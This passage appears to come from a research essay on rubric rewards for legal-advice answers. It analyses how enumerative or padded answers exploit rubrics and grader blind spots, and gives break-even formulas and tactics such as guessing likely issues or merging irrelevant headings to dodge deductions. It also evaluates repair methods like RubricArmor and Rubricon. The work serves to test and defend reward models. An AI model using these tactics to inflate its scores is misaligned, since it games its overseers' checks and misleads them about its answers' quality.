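The outcome part depends on the predicted judgment, the format part depends on the form of the output, and the rubric part scores the process. Each *λ* is a weight. The rubric criteria come from comparing successful and failed attempts at the same cases, and an attempt that never uses a search tool gets no rubric reward. Listing extra issues might earn points for process, but it wouldn't make the predicted judgment more accurate. Advice to the founder has no court judgment to check against, so a reward for it would lack this safeguard.

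*LexReward* turns a classification of legal quality into rubrics and preference data, then uses them to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Whether such a model gives higher scores to answers that list everything would depend partly on which answers were preferred in the data, so a tester would have to score such answers with the model itself.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* is the closest case to an issue-spotting rubric. It trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with rubric rewards and scored them on PLawBench's legal cases. With the plain weighted sum, the two models averaged 68.4 and 69.5 over three runs each, and combining the criteria differently added about seven points. The main comparison doesn't include the untrained models. Human raters also compared 250 pairs of answers from across the paper's tasks, but they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric,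 so we can't tell from their preferences whether the rubric itself rewards too much breadth.

PLawBench scores alone can't distinguish better coverage from drift. To find out which occurred, researchers could test a model on the same PLawBench cases before and after training and apply the checkpoint measures described earlier to its answers.

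## Do revised rubrics withstand a fresh round of enumerative answers?

A tester who finds inversions can try to repair the rubric by deducting points for irrelevant issues, giving the leading issue more weight, limiting how many issues count, rewarding a recommendation, or making some criteria mandatory. Each repair stops some enumerative answers from scoring well, but not others. Most published experiments on repairs come from general chat, health and finance, so for law this section relies largely on the founder's example.

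### Five repairs to the founder's rubric

The table scores four answers to the founder's question. The last is a good exhaustive answer that explains all eight issues in the rubric and ends with six matters her lawyers can check later.

| Rubric | Focused advice | List of twenty | Advice with the list underneath | Good exhaustive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.875 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
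| Deducts 0.25 per irrelevant issue | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Adds 4 points for the leading issue, or for a reasoned recommendation | 0.67 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Counts only the first five issues | 0.50 | up to 0.625 | up to 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Gives zero unless the answer covers competition and makes a recommendation | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gives zero as above and deducts 0.35 per irrelevant issue | 0.50 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.74 |

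The deduction targets the kitchen-sink answer and the long issue list. The list of twenty earns 7 points and loses 13 × 0.25 = 3.25, which leaves 3.75 out of 8, or 0.47, just below the focused advice's score. Pasting the list underneath the advice still raises the score, because the new headings earn 4 points and lose 3.25. The deduction would have to exceed 4/13, or about 0.31, to prevent this.

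Giving the leading issue extra weight, as calculated earlier, puts the focused advice ahead of a list written from the practice area alone, but it still rewards padding. Requiring a recommendation counts against an answer that hedges everything, provided the recommendation must include a reason drawn from the facts. Otherwise an attacker will write "Make the offer, subject to legal advice" above thirty hedged paragraphs and meet the criterion. Even with that condition, the criterion doesn't discourage padding.

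A cap limits how many points an answer that lists everything can earn. But a list that opens with governing law, enforceability, inducing breach, trade secrets and soliciting colleagues still gets five matches out of five and outscores the focused advice. The good exhaustive answer scores no higher than that list, so a cap makes most sense when the client has asked for the few most important issues.

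### When guessing still pays

Suppose an issue has probability *p* of earning *w* points, and otherwise costs *c* points. Raising it pays on average if

$$p\,w - (1-p)\,c > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{c}{w+c}$$

With *w* = 1 and *c* = 0.25, an added issue breaks even if it has a 20 per cent chance of matching the founder's rubric. A random marginal issue matches one time in six (17 per cent), so adding one now lowers the score by about 0.04 points on average. Four of the 17 new headings in the pasted list match (24 per cent), so pasting the list still raises the score.

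A confident lister with knowledge of employment law can rank possible issues by how likely a rubric is to contain them and stop when the chance falls below one in five. If it adds ten issues with a 30 per cent chance each, it gains 10 × (0.30 − 0.70 × 0.25) = 1.25 points on average, or 0.16 on the founder's score, even though on average seven of the ten are irrelevant. Training could make this worse, because a policy trained on thousands of scores may learn which issues rubric authors in each field usually include.

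To make every guess with less than even odds unprofitable, the deduction for a wrong issue has to be at least as large as the credit for a right one. Many rubrics deduct far less. PRBench's guidance is to deduct 1 to 3 points for an irrelevant tangent and award 8 to 10 for a critical element, so a guess at a critical element breaks even at a 9 to 27 per cent chance of being right. Extra weight on the leading issue also makes guessing at it more attractive. If that issue earns 5 points and a wrong guess loses 0.25, a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right gains points on average.

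The rule also assumes that the grader notices every irrelevant issue. If it notices only a share *d* of them, the break-even chance falls to

$$p > \frac{d\,c}{w + d\,c}$$

In the Malaysian contract cases described earlier, GPT-4o rejected only about 24 per cent of irrelevant issues when told to remove them. A grader with that detection rate would lower the founder's break-even chance from 0.20 to about 0.06. Twenty random additions would then raise the focused advice's score from 0.50 to an expected 0.79, despite the deduction. The tester has to measure a grader's detection rate before relying on a penalty.

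### Mandatory criteria

An answer that fails a mandatory criterion gets nothing, however many other points it has collected. Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, applied this rule to 223 professional tasks, including contract negotiations, acquisitions and personnel disputes. The tasks test whether a model recognises what kind of problem it faces when the prompt doesn't say. Each has five mandatory criteria, five for depth and five for excellence. If *g* is the share of depth criteria that an answer meets and *i* is the share of excellence criteria, then

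$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any mandatory criterion fails} \\ 0.40 + 0.35\,g + 0.25\,i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The best of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, met all the mandatory criteria on 27.9 per cent of tasks. Its answers that did so averaged 82.6 per cent. Models that scored zero still met about half of the other criteria, so a plain sum would have given them a respectable mark for polished work on the wrong problem. (Maloo took the best of three runs for each model, and stronger models have appeared since.)

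Many of the mandatory criteria target a wrong answer that experts expected. In one task, a manager needs a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer who has driven three colleagues to quit. The engineer once sued an employer for wrongful termination, and he alone maintains three critical systems. A conventional plan would include feedback from colleagues, which he could attack in court as a conspiracy, so one mandatory criterion fails any plan that relies on such feedback. A plan that listed every usual measure would include this one and score zero. Every frontier model tested wrote an ordinary plan and scored zero.

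About 28 per cent of the 1,131 mandatory criteria test whether the answer avoids a specific trap. These criteria are the most likely to penalise an answer that lists everything, but they suit only content that would do real harm. Payroll tax is a distraction for the founder, so giving an otherwise good answer zero for mentioning it would be excessive.

For the founder, the tester could make two criteria mandatory, one on whether the companies compete and one on whether she should make the offer. The bare list fails both. A hedged answer might pass the first, because KWBench instructs its grader to pass an answer that addresses the substance imperfectly, and "Your company may or may not count as a competitor" arguably does. The criterion should therefore require the answer to give a conclusion and a reason, or to say which missing fact prevents a conclusion. Mandatory criteria don't penalize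 padding, so advice with the list pasted underneath still passes both and collects every other point.

Mandatory criteria also magnify grading errors. If a grader judges each of five mandatory criteria correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, a fully correct answer passes all five only 77 per cent of the time. Mandatory criteria can also slow training. If 5 per cent of a policy's answers to a question pass, about 44 per cent of groups of 16 will contain no passing answer. The answers in such a group all receive the same reward, so they provide no training signal for GRPO.

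### Criteria drawn from strong or current answers

A developer can look for criteria that separate one answer from another instead of choosing penalties by hand. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should compare the best answers available. In theory, training with the usual penalty for straying from the original model multiplies the probability of an answer with reward *r* by a factor proportional to *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>, where β is the strength of that penalty. With β = 0.1, the factor for an answer that scores 1.00 is about 148 times the factor for one that scores 0.50. Mistakes among the top scores therefore do the most damage. A rubric could rank every weak and average answer correctly and still steer training towards padding if it gave padded answers the highest scores.

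Their method scores a pool of answers to a question with the current rubric and selects the top two. A language model then revises the rubric to capture what distinguishes them, and the process repeats. In health, a model trained on the initial rubrics won 21.7 per cent of comparisons with a stronger model. Four rounds of refinement with strong and varied answers raised this to 34.4 per cent, and the score on HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote, rose from 0.300 to 0.351. In finance, the win rate rose from 37.2 to 49.6 per cent. The experiments deliberately used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the comparisons, so the HealthBench result is better evidence that the answers improved. With longer training, performance still eventually declined, but much later than with the initial rubrics.

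The method could easily overlook enumeration. The founder's original rubric would rank enumerative answers at the top of any pool that included them, and comparing two long lists won't show that both are too long. Zhang and colleagues' refinements in health mostly don't discourage enumeration. The most common type, at 16.7 per cent, required explicit statements or justifications, which can give an answer that lists everything more ways to earn points. Only 6.6 per cent introduced penalties or prohibitions. A legal tester should instead compare the highest-scoring enumerative answer with the one experts prefer, since that pair shows what the rubric gets wrong.

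In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) update the rubric during training. According to Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who developed RubricArmor, the method finds new criteria by comparing the policy's answers with reference answers. This comparison could reveal that a policy has started to list everything, provided the reference answers are focused. But Yang and colleagues point out that such methods react only to behaviour the policy has already produced. Because the rubric changes during the run, the tester would also have to rescore every checkpoint with one fixed version before comparing them.

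### Repair by attack

RubricArmor uses the attacker and quality judge described earlier to find weaknesses before training starts. An attack on rubric *R<sub>t</sub>* succeeds when the answer *y<sub>t</sub>* gets full marks and the judge confirms a substantial defect:

$$s(x, y_t; R_t) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad q_t = 1$$

A repair agent then rewrites the criteria. The system accepts the new rubric *R′* if the same answer now scores below 1 and a reviewer approves the change. The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

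Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Averaged over the nine sets, RubricArmor's rubrics identified the better answer 77.09 per cent of the time, compared with 73.97 per cent for Chasing the Tail, the best of the other methods, and 70.11 per cent for rubrics written directly from the question. Longer rubrics don't explain the gain, since the average number of criteria on one group of tests rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

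Removing parts of the method showed why the attacks need to be real answers with confirmed defects. When the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, accuracy was 71.69 per cent. On one set, accuracy was lower than with the directly written rubrics, and Yang and colleagues attribute this to repairs that punished valid answers. When the attacker wrote answers that satisfied the rubric but had no deliberate defect, accuracy was 72.80 per cent. A legal tester who adds penalties for faults that no answer has shown may therefore make the rubric worse.

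They then trained three small models on ordinary chat questions. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure, including every measure that corrected for length or style. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Chasing the Tail won slightly more often than RubricArmor on the uncorrected measures but less often on the corrected ones.

On hard medical conversations that were not used in training, Chasing the Tail's rubrics made all three models' answers more complete but lowered communication quality by 0.3 to 1.5 points. RubricArmor's rubrics also made the answers more complete, but raised communication quality by 2.5 to 3.6 points. If RubricArmor's answers had simply listed more, their communication quality would probably have fallen too. However, these are small changes in language-model ratings, and nobody counted the topics in each answer.

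RubricArmor's rules would accept a repaired rubric that still scores a list above better legal advice. The list of twenty scores 0.875 and beats the founder's focused advice, but it doesn't count as a successful attack because it misses one criterion. A kitchen-sink answer that names all eight issues would count. Suppose the repair agent then adds a ninth criterion, for a reasoned recommendation. The kitchen-sink answer drops to 8/9, or 0.89, and the system accepts the repair because that answer no longer meets every criterion. The focused advice meets the new criterion but scores only 5/9, or 0.56. In law, the tester should accept a repair only if the answer experts prefer scores higher.

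### Looking for omissions

Rubricon, by Tkachenko and colleagues, starts with five draft rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then adds criteria from the other drafts, the question itself and the two probes mentioned earlier. Negative probing starts with a deliberately weak answer that meets every criterion, while completeness probing starts with a good one. A reviewer who can't see the rubric looks for faults in the answer, and another model call turns the valid ones into criteria. Finally, pruning removes misleading criteria.

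Rubric quality was measured as the rank correlation between two orderings of answers from the same eight models, one based on generated rubrics and the other on expert-written rubrics. After two rounds, Rubricon averaged 0.428 over four benchmarks, compared with 0.393 for the best alternative. On one of these benchmarks, PRBench, which has 656 finance and law tasks, the correlation rose from 0.421 for the selected draft to 0.516. This is the only evidence from law for any of these methods, and it pools law with finance. Generated and expert-written rubrics can also agree because both reward listing. Training on Rubricon's rubrics raised a model's score on physicians' criteria to 0.739, compared with 0.708 for the same alternative, but those criteria may also reward listing.

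Completeness probing could encourage listing because it looks only for what a good answer left out, and each omission it finds becomes another way to earn points. In the first round, it increased the average rubric from 28.3 to 31.0 criteria and the correlation with expert rubrics from 0.388 to 0.395. By the end of the second round, rubrics for PRBench averaged 38.8 criteria, compared with 16.6 for the experts' rubrics.

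The prompts include some safeguards. The reviewer may not flag a caveat about facts the user never mentioned, or an item that an answer could leave out and still answer the question correctly. The model that writes the criteria must check whether an answer could meet a new criterion and still get the central question wrong. If so, it should drop the criterion or give it the lowest weight, 1 point instead of 3 or 5. The criterion "Mentions trade secrets" would get at most 1 point, since an answer can meet it and still give the founder the wrong advice. But fifteen such criteria would together outweigh two critical ones.

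Neither probe tests for excess. The negative probe's attacker is told to prefer omissions, vagueness and minimal effort. It might write a bare list or an answer that hedges everything, but it is unlikely to write thirty correct paragraphs. The reviewers report what is missing or treated superficially, but they aren't told to report that thirteen issues don't belong.

Pruning could remove a criterion that would help against enumerative answers, such as "Does not raise issues unrelated to the hire." It flags criteria about what an answer should not do, because an empty answer passes them. It makes exceptions for necessary safety rules and for cases where only a negative wording makes sense. Pruning also flags criteria that reward hedging. This helps against noncommittal answers but could hurt an answer with a correct statement that a point depends on the missing contract.

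A tester can check whether completeness probing encourages lists by saving the rubric before and after that step and scoring the padded series with both versions. If the score gained per added marginal issue rises, the step has increased the reward for listing. The new criteria raise the total points available, so the tester should compare normalised scores rather than raw points.

### Issues the rubric's author missed

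Deducting points for irrelevant issues requires someone to decide which issues are irrelevant. Suppose an answer includes a warning to the founder that the engineer may have to serve a long notice period before he can start. The warning is useful, but a rule that deducts points for every issue outside the rubric's eight would lower the answer's score.

This conflicts with a rule in German law examinations that an examiner must not mark a defensible solution as wrong. The conflict is clearest when a candidate argues well for a point that the rubric's author hadn't thought of. Deducting points for a bare heading is easier to justify, because it offers no argument to defend. Mandatory criteria make the conflict more serious, because an answer that takes a different but defensible route can lose all its points.

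Tkachenko and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they compared answers with an expert's reference answer and turned the differences into criteria. The criteria tended to require the expert's particular choices, so valid alternatives would have lost points. Their prompts now include a check for whether a correct answer that took a different approach could fail a proposed criterion. If it could, the criterion is given a lower weight or removed.

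Legal graders can protect defensible answers by sorting issues into three groups:

- expected issues, which earn points
- defensible extras, which neither earn nor lose points
- irrelevant issues, which lose points

When an answer raises a new issue, a practitioner decides how to classify it, and the decision applies to all later answers. The notice period might then become a ninth expected issue. The six later checks in the good exhaustive answer would count as defensible extras, and its score would rise from 0.81 back to 1.00. This takes time, and it's hard to do during training, when thousands of answers need scores at once. A model could classify new issues provisionally if lawyers checked a sample, especially of the issues it marked for a penalty.

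Graders may apply deductions unevenly even when the groups are clear. In JudgmentBench, GPT-5.4 deducted the most from the answers meant to be best, which were also the longest. An uneven penalty can be worse than none if it falls mainly on thorough answers. The tester should therefore have lawyers check, separately for short and long answers, how often the grader penalises a valid issue and how often it fails to penalise an irrelevant one.

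### The retest

The last row of the table shows why a repaired rubric needs new attacks. Mandatory criteria combined with a deduction of 0.35 per irrelevant heading put the focused advice ahead of both answers that contain the list, and the good exhaustive answer ahead of all three. But that deduction was chosen with this list in mind. An attacker could merge the thirteen irrelevant headings into two, as in the earlier F1 example, and paste the result under the advice. The total deduction would then fall from 4.55 points to 0.70, and the score would rise from 0.43 to 0.91.

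Once the revised rubrics are final, the tester should bring in writers who had no part in the first round. These should include models from other developers and preferably a few lawyers, because a model that helped repair the rubric may miss the weaknesses that remain in it. This time, the rubric-aware writers should also know the scoring rule, so that they can try merging issues, opening with an empty recommendation or staying just under a cap. The old enumerative answers are worth rescoring only to check that the revisions fixed the faults they were meant to fix.

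If the tester used 40 tasks to choose a general rule, such as the size of the deduction, the retest needs different tasks. Lawyers have to compare the new answers as they did the old ones, because a new attacker may write an answer the lawyers prefer.

The tester then scores each new answer with both the old and the revised rubric. Without the old scores, a lower inversion rate might mean only that the new attackers were weaker. Suppose the new answers produce 14 inversions in 40 tasks under the old rubrics, and the revision removes ten of them but creates one, leaving five. If the revision made no difference overall, a split at least as lopsided as 10 to 1, in either direction, would occur about 1 per cent of the time, so the result is good evidence of improvement. But the inversion rate under the revised rubrics is still 12.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 5 to 26 per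 cent.

Three controls test whether the revised rubric just penalizes long answers. The good exhaustive answer should still beat every enumerative answer. An answer shouldn't lose points for raising a valid issue that the rubric's author missed. If the client asked for a checklist, a complete checklist should still beat a short one. The tester should set the acceptable failure rate for each control in advance, because a rubric can reach an inversion rate of zero by rewarding only brevity.

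None of the published repairs has passed a test like this. PReMISE reran attacks after its repairs, and more than a third still succeeded, but the attacks weren't legal lists and the comparison had no good exhaustive answer as a control. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Tkachenko and colleagues report an attack on their finished rubrics by a model that hadn't helped to build them. Both studies, like Chasing the Tail, did train new policies against the finished rubrics, which is a useful kind of attack because training reinforces whatever earns points. But without counts of the issues listed and data on their relevance, better scores after training can't show that the policies avoided listing everything. Rubric Dropout removes criteria at random during training but doesn't repair the criteria themselves.
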